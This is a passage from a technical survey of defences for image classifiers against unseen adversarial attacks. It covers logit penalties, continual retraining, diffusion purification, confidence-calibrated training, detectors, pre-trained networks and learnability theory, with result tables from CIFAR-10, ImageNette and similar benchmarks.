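| ℓ∞ | None | 85.5% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 56.3% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| ℓ∞ | VR | 82.6% | 51.5% | 19.0% | 62.1% | 50.5% | 5.1% |
| ℓ∞ | ALR | 83.2% | 51.5% | 19.5% | 61.0% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
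| ℓ∞ | UR | 78.0% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 51.6% | 8.4% |
| ℓ∞ | GR | 80.7% | 46.1% | 34.6% | 70.5% | 52.1% | 6.3% |

For ℓ2-trained models, union accuracy rises from 0.1% to at most 6.2%, still below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, while clean accuracy falls by 1 to 4 points. The noise penalties raise accuracy most on StAdv and ReColor, but they reduce accuracy under the training attack, by more than 10 points for ℓ∞ training with UR. VR and ALR preserve accuracy under the training attack.

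The benefit is uneven across attacks. StAdv and ReColor account for about three fifths of the total gain that ALR gives the ℓ2-trained model over the twelve attacks. Over the eight ImageNet-UA attacks alone, average accuracy rises only from 49.6% to 51.8%, and accuracy under Gabor, Glitch and Kaleidoscope falls slightly. The penalty seems to help mostly with smooth changes to position and colour.

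Some of the gain on StAdv and ReColor may also reflect a weak search. Dai and colleagues tested these two attacks with 20 gradient steps, but used attacks from AutoAttack for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness. A penalty that flattens the logits around each image could make gradients less useful to an attacker. A stronger search over warps would help settle the question. StAdv accuracy also depends heavily on the penalty strength λ. It was 2.3%, 4.3% and 17.4% at λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and another ℓ2-trained model with λ = 1 reached 48.2% with almost the same clean accuracy.

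The choice of training attack matters at least as much as the penalty. Dai and colleagues also applied ALR at λ = 0.5 to models trained on other attacks. Models trained on StAdv, Elastic, Gabor, Snow, Pixel or Wood all stayed below 0.1% union accuracy over the twelve attacks, while the JPEG model reached 3.4% and the ReColor model 2.3%. Penalising a model's response to its training attack doesn't fix the problem if training on that attack leaves the model with almost no robustness to pixel noise.

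### The case for updating a deployed model

Under the usual definition of robustness, the defender trains a model once and loses if any later attack succeeds too often. In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues argue that this leaves out what the defender should do next. In their example, someone will probably find a way past a social media filter eventually, but the same trick shouldn't keep working for months. They want defences to include a way to recover, which they call adversarial resilience.

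Suppose that a new attack appears at time t′, when the deployed model is M_{t′}. Write K_old for the attacks that existed before, K_new for the same list with the new attack added, and E(M, K) for a model's error over a list. A resilient defence satisfies

$$E(M_{t'},K_{\text{old}})\le\delta_k,\qquad E(M_{t'},K_{\text{new}})\le\delta_u,\qquad E(M_{t'+\Delta t},K_{\text{new}})\le\delta_k$$

with δ_k ≤ δ_u. The model must already handle the old attacks, may do worse when the new one arrives, and must return to the stricter standard within the recovery time Δt. Error on clean images must stay below a separate limit throughout. For example, a company might accept 30% error on familiar attacks and 60% when a new one appears, and allow itself one day to get back to 30%. The error can be an average over attacks, the worst case on each image, or the worst combination of attacks applied one after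 another.

Resilience is hard to achieve because the defender sees only the inputs that attackers send, without the correct labels or clean originals that adversarial training normally needs. The defender may also have only a few examples of a new attack. Attackers who know that the model learns from its inputs can poison it by sending inputs that damage it when it trains on them.

Dai and colleagues therefore propose an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns the definition of each new attack when a research group publishes it or the company's own security team finds it. The defender can then run the attack on training images that already have labels, and doesn't have to train on anything an attacker has sent. The same two tolerances and recovery time apply.

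This version doesn't account for secrecy. The recovery time starts when the defender learns of the attack, so an attacker who keeps a method secret can go on using it. The 2024 definition requires only the looser tolerance while the attack stays secret, and the 2025 definition measures error only over attacks that the defender knows.

Two simple strategies meet part of the definition. A defender can retrain from scratch on every known attack whenever a new one is discovered, but this makes the recovery time long. Or the defender can deploy one model meant for unseen attacks and never update it, but this means permanently tolerating a high error. Fine-tuning the existing model is a compromise.

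### Retraining on one attack after another

Continual robust training starts with adversarial training on the attacks known at deployment, then fine-tunes the model whenever a new one appears. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Dai and colleagues introduced ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor in that order. The first stage lasted 100 epochs and each later stage lasted 10. For the results in the table, the model trained only on the newest attack at each stage.

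| Newest attack | ALR penalty | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union of attacks known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | No | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 69.7% |
| ℓ2 | Yes | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 69.8% |
| StAdv | No | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| StAdv | Yes | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| ℓ∞ | No | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 8.0% |
| ℓ∞ | Yes | 69.2% | 47.3% | 42.1% | 68.6% | 36.7% |
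| ReColor | No | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| ReColor | Yes | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |

Robustness to an earlier attack often doesn't survive retraining on a new one. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on StAdv cut ℓ2 accuracy from 69.7% to 45.5%, and the next round, on ℓ∞ attacks, cut StAdv accuracy from 54.5% to 11.2%. Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn a series of tasks, call this catastrophic forgetting. With the penalty, ℓ2 accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2% in the StAdv round, and StAdv accuracy fell from 61.5% to 47.3% in the ℓ∞ round. Union accuracy had still fallen to 19.2% by the end.

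The penalty makes the biggest difference when a new attack first appears. Immediately after StAdv is added to the known attacks, the unpenalised model's union accuracy over the two known attacks is at most 2.1%, so the defender would face about 98% error during the recovery time. The penalised model's union accuracy is between 31.3%, its score over all four attacks, and 48.2%.

Defenders can train on old attacks alongside new ones, because they can rerun any attack whose definition they have. This makes forgetting easier to prevent than in most continual learning. Dai and colleagues replayed the old attacks using either MAX or error-proportional sampling.

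Adding ALR to error-proportional sampling raised union accuracy after all four attacks from 29.4% to 34.9%. MAX fine-tuning reached 36.0%, but its last update took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for sampling with ALR. The whole sequence with sampling and ALR took 26.9 hours, including 17.2 for the first stage, while MAX training from scratch took 61 hours. The fairest speed comparison is with the fastest method of training from scratch, which picks attacks at random and takes about 12 hours for each update. Fine-tuning is three to four times as fast as that.

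Sampling with ALR also had the highest average accuracy, at 58.9%, compared with 54.5% for the best model trained from scratch. It isn't clear why learning the attacks in sequence worked better than learning them together. Dai and colleagues suggest that robustness to well-chosen attacks transfers between them.

Small differences in these results deserve caution, because the unpenalised ℓ2 model scored 44.9% under ReColor here, but what appears to be the same kind of model scored 33.7% in the twelve-attack test.

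### Other datasets and other starting points

The result depends heavily on the dataset and on the first attack. Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, and also with a sequence that started with ℓ∞ and introduced ℓ2 last. The table gives the final union accuracy over all four attacks.

| Dataset | First attack | MAX from scratch | MAX fine-tuning | Sampling | Sampling with ALR |
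|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 37.4% | 36.0% | 29.4% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 37.4% | 41.5% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 55.3% | 41.4% | 36.3% | 42.6% |
| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | 55.3% | 54.2% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 18.7% | 14.6% | 10.6% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 19.2% | 18.6% | 15.8% | 16.0% |

On ImageNette and CIFAR-100, training from scratch did better than every kind of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, ALR made almost no difference to the sequence that started with ℓ∞ and lowered union accuracy in the one that started with ℓ2. Dai and colleagues think this is because robustness to several attacks is hard to achieve on that dataset. Clean accuracy there is mostly between 60% and 70%, and accuracy under StAdv or ℓ∞ attacks is much lower.

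Starting with ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 raised union accuracy for every kind of fine-tuning on all three datasets. With sampling alone, the gain was 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.3 on ImageNette, more than ALR added in either case. This may be partly because ℓ∞ attacks are the hardest of the four for most of these models, and an ℓ∞-trained model has the full 100 epochs to learn to resist them. The choice of first attack therefore matters for a defender who already knows several, but neither theorem provides a way to choose it.

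Dai and colleagues also tested 144 pairs of a first and a second attack on ImageNette, to separate the effects of the penalty at each stage. Using a penalty only in the first stage usually improved the model after fine-tuning, and ALR and VR helped more consistently than random noise. During fine-tuning, ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs but lowered clean accuracy. The gain in union accuracy was 8.7 points, for example, when the model moved from StAdv to Kaleidoscope. The noise penalties mostly did harm at that stage, so a defender who uses them to reduce the compute needed for the first stage should drop them before fine-tuning.

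### Other continual defences

Other researchers assume instead that the defender receives a few examples of each new attack. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that collects attacked images and their correct labels from web crawlers, security staff and users. It leaves the target model unchanged and trains a second model to handle attacked images.

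The second model gives each new attack its own set of classes. With ten original classes numbered 0 to 9, a cat might be class 3 under the initial attack, class 13 under the next and class 23 under the one after. The system divides the predicted class number by ten and takes the remainder, so all three mean "cat". Each update trains only the newly added classes. For each class under each attack, the system stores one typical set of features instead of the images, which saves memory and helps to preserve what the model learned earlier. A small third network combines the answers of the two models to keep accuracy on clean images high.

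Wang and colleagues found that the system's performance levelled off as the number of attacks grew, and suggest that it could become a lasting defence after adapting to enough different attacks. The evidence is limited, because the attackers in their tests know the target model's design but not the defence. Dai and colleagues also point out that all the attacks are different searches within the same ℓ∞ set. Levelling off on these attacks doesn't show that the system would be robust to warps or snow.

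Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, try to prevent forgetting by keeping the training for different attacks partly separate. Their network has a pool of small add-on modules called experts. Each new attack gets its own router, a single layer that selects which experts to use and how much weight to give each one. The attack used on an image is unknown at test time, so another network selects the router. To train that network without storing old images, the method keeps only the mean and spread of each past attack's features and samples artificial features from them.

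After training on seven attacks in turn on ImageNet, the model scored between 60.7% and 64.1% under each of them, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for the best earlier method. These figures may overstate its robustness. For all seven defences compared, the one-step FGSM attack did more damage than PGD, which takes many steps and should be stronger. The PGD images may have come from a poor search or from an attack on a different network. Most of the seven attacks are also different ways of searching for small pixel changes, so the test provides little evidence about robustness to new kinds of change.

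Studies still rarely test defences on long sequences of attacks. According to *SHIELD* (2025), AIR, the first framework for continual adversarial defence, had been tested on only two or three attacks.

Systems that learn from collected examples are also vulnerable to poisoning, which continual adaptive robustness assumes does not happen. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes an attack on models that learn in stages. The attacker tampers with the training data for one update so that the model learns less from later ones. An attacker who can slip images into a defence's training data could use this approach to slow the defence's recovery from the next attack.

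## Can a defence rely less on the attacks it was trained on?

Retraining helps only after the defender has learned of a new attack. Other defences are meant to depend less on particular attacks. Some clean each image before classifying it, others reject images that look suspicious, and others start from a network trained on a very large collection of images.

### Removing the attack with a diffusion model

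Purification passes each image through a generative model before an ordinary classifier labels it. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. The generator is trained only on clean images, so neither it nor the classifier has been trained on attacks.

DiffPure first mixes the incoming image x′ with random noise z:

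$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{a}\,x'+\sqrt{1-a}\,z$$

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image survives. The diffusion model then works backwards in many small steps. At each step it estimates which part of the picture is noise, subtracts some of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. After the last step the picture looks clean again, and the classifier labels it.

At any one pixel, the noise is much larger than the attack. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a shift of about 0.063. With a = 0.9, the mixing shrinks this to 0.060 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large.

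But an attack is a pattern across the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and along the direction of the attack the clean and attacked versions still differ by

$$\frac{\sqrt{3072}\times 0.060}{0.32}\approx 10$$

standard deviations after the noise. The noise hides the pattern without erasing it, so purification works only if the generator replaces what remains with natural detail. Adding more noise hides more of the attack but also more of the object, and the generator may then draw something else. Even on clean images, purification has a cost. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored 96.8% alone and 89.2% behind DiffPure.

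### Why stronger tests lowered the scores

To attack a purified classifier properly, the attacker needs gradients through the purifier as well as the classifier. Computing them takes a lot of memory, because the computation normally stores the intermediate results of every denoising step. A common shortcut, BPDA, runs the purifier as usual but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged, so the gradient can point in a poor direction. Gradient checkpointing avoids this approximation by storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the others.

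Randomness causes another problem, because the same image gives a different gradient each time it passes through the purifier. The attacker can average the gradient over several runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Dou and colleagues used 200 steps of PGD with 20 runs per step in their main tests, or 4,000 purifications per test image.

DiffPure scored 78.5% under BPDA and 42.2% under PGD with full gradients, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The two tests used different classifiers, but this probably explains little of the drop, because Dou and colleagues' own best purifier fell from 85.4% to 62.1% with the same classifier throughout. Under three attacks that ignored the purifier, DiffPure scored between 88.3% and 90.5%, about the same as on clean images.

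AutoAttack is also unreliable here. It left Dou and colleagues' best purifier with 75.8% accuracy, compared with 62.1% under PGD with EOT. This undermines the paper's comparison with adversarial training, which uses AutoAttack for both kinds of defence. Under AutoAttack, the purifier leads the best adversarially trained network, which scored 63.4%, by 12 percentage points, but it trails by about a point if each defence is judged by the strongest attack reported for it. Its lead also disappears on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. However, the adversarially trained networks had a million extra training images, and the purifier did not.

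### Newer purifiers on unseen pixel attacks

ADBM, a 2025 successor to DiffPure, fine-tunes the diffusion model to recover the clean original from a noisy attacked image. This fine-tuning requires attacked images, which ADBM generates with ℓ∞ attacks.

AMRM-Pure removes the attack by a different route. It relies on a network that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the others. Attacks disturb the network's estimate of which patches are related, so the reconstruction gets worse. The defence changes the image in small steps to reduce this reconstruction error:

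$$x^{s}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x^{s-1}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1}))\big)$$

where L_rec is the reconstruction error, λ is the step size and clip limits the total change. This is projected gradient descent with the defender choosing the direction. The method comes with two reconstruction networks, a masked autoencoder (MAE) and MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also trains on images with hidden patches. In the versions tested on unseen attacks, the purifier has also trained on ℓ∞ attacks against itself and the classifier together.

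The table gives robust accuracy under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12 and ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1. None of the purifiers was trained on either type of attack.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-100, ℓ1 | CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | SVHN, ℓ1 | SVHN, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 44.3% | 60.8% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| ADBM | 49.6% | 63.3% | – | – | 51.2% | 65.7% |
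| AMRM-Pure with MAE | 44.4% | 60.7% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 47.1% | 60.5% |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT | 65.1% | 73.6% | 41.2% | 43.3% | 55.5% | 70.2% |

AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT has the highest score in every column, but the size of its lead is uncertain. For what should be the same ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10, the paper lists its score as 69.6%, 73.6% and 75.5% in different places, and ADBM's as both 63.3% and 66.3%. The lead could therefore be from 3 to 12 points. Each test also used only 512 images.

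The attacks were adapted to each defence by computing gradients through its purifier and classifier. But they used the same method for every defence, and AMRM-Pure may need a different one. Its update uses the sign of a gradient, and the sign function is flat everywhere except where it jumps. The exact gradient is therefore the same as if the correction at each step were constant, so it contains no information about how the purifier will respond to a change in the image. An attack that replaced the sign with a smooth function would be a better test.

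Dou and colleagues tried one attack designed for their method, which looks for images that fool the classifier but are easy to reconstruct. Accuracy stayed at about 87% to 88% even when 90% of the weight was on fooling the classifier. An attack so similar to the ordinary one should reduce accuracy nearly as much, so the search for these images probably worked poorly.

The best purifier also gets much of its robustness from the attacks it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks raised its ℓ∞ score from 50.6% to 62.1% and its ℓ2 score from 64.5% to 73.6%. The ℓ2 improvement shows some generalisation, but only from one kind of pixel noise to another.

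### Teaching a model to be unsure

A model that can abstain doesn't need to classify every attacked image correctly, only to avoid confident mistakes, and learning theory offers some guarantees for such models. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) argues that ordinary adversarial training encourages confident mistakes because it trains the model to be highly confident in the correct class everywhere inside the training set S(x). This gives the model no sensible rule for inputs further away, whereas it could apply a rule of low confidence to any input.

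Their method, CCAT, trains on half clean and half attacked images. The attack looks for the change δ that gives a wrong class the highest confidence. The model then has to match a target that mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all K classes:

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\frac1K,\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

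where onehot(y) puts all the probability on the correct class. The experiments use ρ = 10, which makes the target confidence fall quickly. For a change a tenth the size of the budget, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so with ten classes the correct one has a target probability of 41%. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001 and the target is almost uniform.

CCAT also eases the problem of overlapping perturbation sets. Suppose the data contain only two images, with different labels and probabilities of 30% and 70%, and they are exactly ε apart, so each lies in the other's perturbation set. Stutz and colleagues prove that the best model under adversarial training gets the rarer image wrong, for an error of 30%. CCAT can get both right, because it trains the model to be uncertain when one image appears as an attacked version of the other, so the model learns the labels from the clean training images.

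After training, the defender sets a confidence threshold that rejects at most 1% of the clean images the model classifies correctly. The main score is calculated over the test images for which the attacker can find at least one version that passes the threshold. It is the share of those images for which the model misclassifies any version that passes. An attack that only causes a rejection does not count as an error.

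The table shows this error, so lower is better. Every defence may reject images. CCAT's training and the "ℓ∞" column both use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. In the last column, the attacker may repaint a border three pixels wide. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked images. The Mahalanobis detector flags images with unusual features.

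| Dataset | Defence | Clean, no rejection | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, double budget | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ adversarial training | 19.4% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 72.3% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 15.2% | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 96.9% | 36.9% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis detector | 6.4% | 94.1% | 95.3% | 90.6% | 97.6% | 49.8% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 10.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 23.0% | 66.1% |
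| SVHN | ℓ∞ adversarial training | 5.9% | 48.3% | 87.1% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 89.4% | 26.0% |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis detector | 3.3% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 78.1% | 67.5% | 41.5% | 9.9% |
| SVHN | CCAT | 2.9% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 31.7% | 3.5% | 3.7% |

CCAT generalises to other norms much better than adversarial training and keeps more of its clean accuracy. These tests are demanding, with an ℓ2 budget of 2, four times the common 0.5. But on CIFAR-10 CCAT is worse than adversarial training under the training attack, and it makes errors on 92.4% of images when the ℓ∞ budget doubles. CCAT's main idea was to extend low confidence just beyond the training budget, but this hardly works for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. CCAT works very well far from the data. When the attacker started from random noise instead of a photograph, it rejected every image, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model accepted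 72.5%.

Stutz and colleagues attacked CCAT's confidence directly, using seven attacks for each norm with up to 50 restarts, and counted the worst result for each image. On SVHN, the strongest single run caused an error of 23.6%, but all the runs together caused 39.1%. For adversarial training with half clean images, the error rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to break. The larger increase for CCAT may also mean that the search is still missing successful attacks, since gradients provide little guidance when a model is equally unsure across a wide region.

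### Detectors and attackers who know about them

A detector leaves the classifier alone and decides separately whether an image has been attacked. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features f are from the average features μ_c of each class, allowing for how much the features normally vary:

$$M_c=(f-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If even the nearest class is far away, the detector treats the image as suspicious. In Stutz and colleagues' tests it did poorly both on the ℓ∞ attacks that they count as seen and on most of the unseen ones, even though their attacks targeted the classifier and not the detector.

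MetaAdvDet (2019) addresses new attacks more directly. It trains on many small detection tasks built from different attacks, so that it can recognise a new attack from a few labelled examples. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on 13 attacks, where its accuracy was between 41% and 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. MetaAdvDet had only one labelled example to adapt from, which may not have suited it.

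Kaul and colleagues' own detector checks for a mismatch between an image's pixels and its features, because an attack usually changes the pixels only slightly but moves the features towards another class. The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours twice, once by features and once by pixels, and compares how the two groups are arranged and which classes they contain. It makes the same comparison with the centres of large clusters. These comparisons give six numbers, which a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to classify the image as clean or attacked.

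Before comparing pixels, the detector rounds each value to a neighbouring prime number. With two decimal places, 0.38 is treated as 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit for each pixel decides whether the value becomes 0.37 or 0.41. An attacker who doesn't know the bits can't compute the rounded image exactly.

On CIFAR-10, the detector was right more than 95% of the time under 12 of the 13 attacks, including a patch attack (98.0%) and rotations and shifts (96.8%). The exception was Gaussian blur, at 85.7%. These figures show that it can detect many kinds of attack, but they do not test generalisation. The support vector machine must be trained on attacked images, and the results do not separate the attacks used in training from new ones.

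Under certain assumptions, the detector's theory guarantees a gap between clean and attacked images. The guaranteed gap grows with the square of the attack's budget, minus a term that depends on how spread out clean images are, so it can be zero for small changes.

Attackers can also target the detector, and Stutz and colleagues cite earlier work in which this defeated several published detectors. Kaul and colleagues tested an attacker who knows everything except the secret bits. The attacker maximises

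$$L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[C(x',x;b)\big]$$

where C measures how far the features and the rounded pixels have moved from those of the original image, and the expectation averages over guesses of the bits b. Detection fell to between 84% and 90%.

A stronger attacker could probably do better. The detector doesn't require the features to stay close to the original's, and keeping them close makes it harder to change the classifier's answer. The attacker could instead target the six numbers and the final decision directly.

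The secret bits may also add very little protection. Accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% as Kaul and colleagues increased the number of decimal places from three to eight. With eight places, neighbouring primes are so close that rounding changes a pixel by at most a few millionths. Most of the detector's success therefore seems to come from comparing pixels with features, which an attacker can do without knowing the bits.

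### Starting from a pre-trained network

DINOv2 ranked first on ImageNet-UA without any adversarial training, which suggests that pre-training can help against unseen attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares pre-trained networks on a much larger scale. It adapts 40 networks, with 5 to 90 million weights, to each of six small image collections, such as flowers, aircraft and satellite photographs of land use. The largest collection has 6,922 training images.

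Some of the networks use convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, some use attention, which can relate distant parts of an image, and some use both. Each was pre-trained on labelled images, unlabelled images, captioned images, or labelled images altered by attacks.

The study adapts each network by adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, using either the ordinary loss or TRADES. The TRADES loss is

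$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

where the KL divergence compares the predictions on the clean image x and the attacked image x′, and the study sets β to 1. Each network trains in three ways: all its weights for 50 epochs, all its weights for 5 epochs, or only the last layer for 50 epochs. That makes 1,440 trained models. Each then faces clean images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and common corruptions such as blur and snow.

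ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network pre-trained on the labelled images of ImageNet-22k, did best overall when all its weights were trained with TRADES for 50 epochs. The table gives average accuracies over the six datasets and five tests, calculated from the study's total scores. Each row after the first changes one main feature of this best setup.

| What changes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
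| Nothing (the winner) | 66.0% |
| Pre-training on captioned images | 64.7% |
| Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet-1k | 55.4% |
| Ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-1k, a smaller collection | 54.7% |
| Ordinary adversarial loss instead of TRADES | 53.3% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny, about a third of the size | 50.2% |
| ViT-base, an attention network of similar size | 30.7% |

More pre-training data helped this network more than adversarial pre-training did. With less computation for fine-tuning, networks with adversarial pre-training ranked highest, but the best average accuracy after five epochs was only 26%.

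This ranking doesn't isolate robustness to unseen attacks. One of the five tests uses clean images and another uses the ℓ∞ attack from training, so a model can rise in the ranking by improving on those. Of the other three, the corruptions aren't chosen to find the worst case, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks are pixel noise. ConvNeXt-base is therefore the best choice for this mixture of tests, but the ranking doesn't show that it is the best against attacks such as warps or recolouring.

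The advantage of convolutional networks may also depend on the setting. On ImageNet-UA, the ℓ∞-trained ViT-base scored higher than the ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt-base. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses small datasets and limits the search for good training settings to 140 minutes of computation per combination, so networks that are slow or hard to tune may score lower than they could. ConvNeXt-tiny with one kind of pre-training averaged 55% with TRADES and 30% with the ordinary loss, and a gap that large suggests that some runs trained badly.

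The study also reports that adversarially pre-trained networks benefit from using a different loss in fine-tuning than in pre-training. But all of these networks had used the ordinary adversarial loss in pre-training, so the different loss was always TRADES, which did better in general.

### What each approach assumes about the attacker

Purification depends on an attack leaving traces that a model of natural images will remove. This is plausible for pixel noise but much less so for snow or a smooth warp, because a snowy scene or a slightly bent object can look natural, so the model may leave the change in place. The defender also benefits if purification is too slow for attackers to make many attempts. DiffPure took 12.4 seconds to purify 32 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card. At that speed, 4,000 purifications take about 26 minutes, before computing any gradients. This slows attacks down,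 but a determined attacker who needs only one successful image can still carry them out.

Rejection can work against any type of change that lowers the model's confidence or triggers the detector, but it relies on the attacker gaining nothing from a refusal. A content filter can send doubtful images to a human reviewer, but a self-driving car has to keep driving, and someone who wants to disrupt a service may only need to make it refuse. False alarms can also far outnumber attacks. If a million images include 100 attacks, a threshold that rejects 1% of clean images will produce about 10,000 false alarms and catch at most 100 attacks.

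A defender who relies on pre-training assumes that the attacker's changes resemble variation in the images the network has already learned from. The networks in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also depend on ℓ∞ fine-tuning, so the defender still chooses a perturbation set and relies on good features to extend the robustness beyond it.

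## What can be proved when the perturbation set is unknown?

Researchers judge purifiers, detectors and pre-trained networks by experiment, so a better attack can overturn the result. Learning theorists look for guarantees that hold whatever the attacker does. The bounds on the difference in loss between two attacks don't give such a guarantee, because nobody can evaluate the bounds without having both attacks.

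The theory mostly deals with two labels, + and −, and a class of models the defender considers, such as all networks of one design. The robust error of a model f, written R_S(f), is the probability that some change in the allowed set S makes f misclassify a random example.

A class of models is robustly learnable if one training procedure, called a learner, works for every data distribution and every perturbation set. Given enough examples, the learner must with high probability produce a model whose robust error is at most ε above the lowest in the class. Most results below cover the realisable case, in which some model in the class has zero robust error.

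### Two ways to measure a class of models

The VC dimension of a class, written d, is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold model on a line labels inputs + up to a point t and − beyond it. Moving t can give any single input either label, but no threshold labels the left of two inputs − and the right one +, so d = 1. Without an attacker, a class is learnable exactly when d is finite.

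If the defender knows the perturbation set, robust learning in the realisable case needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved this slightly earlier in a different way.

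A single robustly trained model can fail even when d = 1, so both methods train many models on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri include each example in each part with probability one half. Each model is robust on the examples in its part, so it can fail on 20 particular examples only if its part left out all 20, which happens for about one part in a million. Since d also limits how many different patterns of failure the class can produce, few of the models can fail on many examples.

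When the perturbation set is unknown, the Littlestone dimension matters too. It is defined by a guessing game. In each round, an opponent picks an input, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent reveals the correct label. These labels must always fit at least one model in the class. The Littlestone dimension, written m here, is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner.

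With eight thresholds, m = 3. The opponent repeatedly picks an input that half of the remaining thresholds label + and half label −, then declares the learner's guess wrong. This leaves four thresholds, then two, then one. A learner that always sides with the majority of the remaining thresholds makes at most three mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. If t can be any real number, the opponent can keep halving the interval that could contain t, so m is infinite even though d is still 1. Random data rarely fall in this interval once it is narrow, but an attacker can target it every time.

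### Why unaltered data are not enough

Suppose half of the data points are the input 0 with label + and the other half are the input 1 with label −. The models are threshold classifiers, and the defender knows that the true perturbation set is one of two.

| Candidate | Altered versions of 0 | Altered versions of 1 | Right answer at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 0.5 | 1 | + |
| B | 0 | 0.5 and 1 | − |

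A threshold at 0.7 is perfectly robust under A, and one at 0.2 is perfectly robust under B. But the training data look the same in both cases, and a million more examples wouldn't help classify 0.5. Whichever label a model assigns there, its robust error is 50% under one of the candidates. A perfect model does exist here, unlike in the case of the overlapping sets around a handwritten 3 and 5, but the defender can't tell which model it is.

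One successful attack can reveal the true set. If the model answers + at 0.5 and B is the true set, an attacker can fool the model by changing 1 to 0.5. Once the defender sees this attack and learns that the original label was −, only B remains possible. Alternatively, the model can abstain at 0.5 and answer normally at 0 and 1. It then gives no wrong answers under either candidate, which is sufficient if refusing an altered input counts as a success.

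### Learning from an attacker

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, study what a learner that knows nothing about the perturbation set can achieve by interacting with an attacker. The most powerful kind of access is a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a model and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns an allowed change that fools the model or certifies that none exists. The table compares this oracle with two weaker kinds of access in the realisable case, leaving out constants and the dependence on δ.

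| Access to the attacker | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect attack oracle during training | Robust error of at most ε | m/ε examples and m²/ε queries |
| One fixed attack procedure during training, possibly imperfect | Error of at most ε under that same procedure | (m log m)/ε examples and queries |
| A real attacker after deployment | At most m successful attacks in total | The defender must see each successful attack and its true label |

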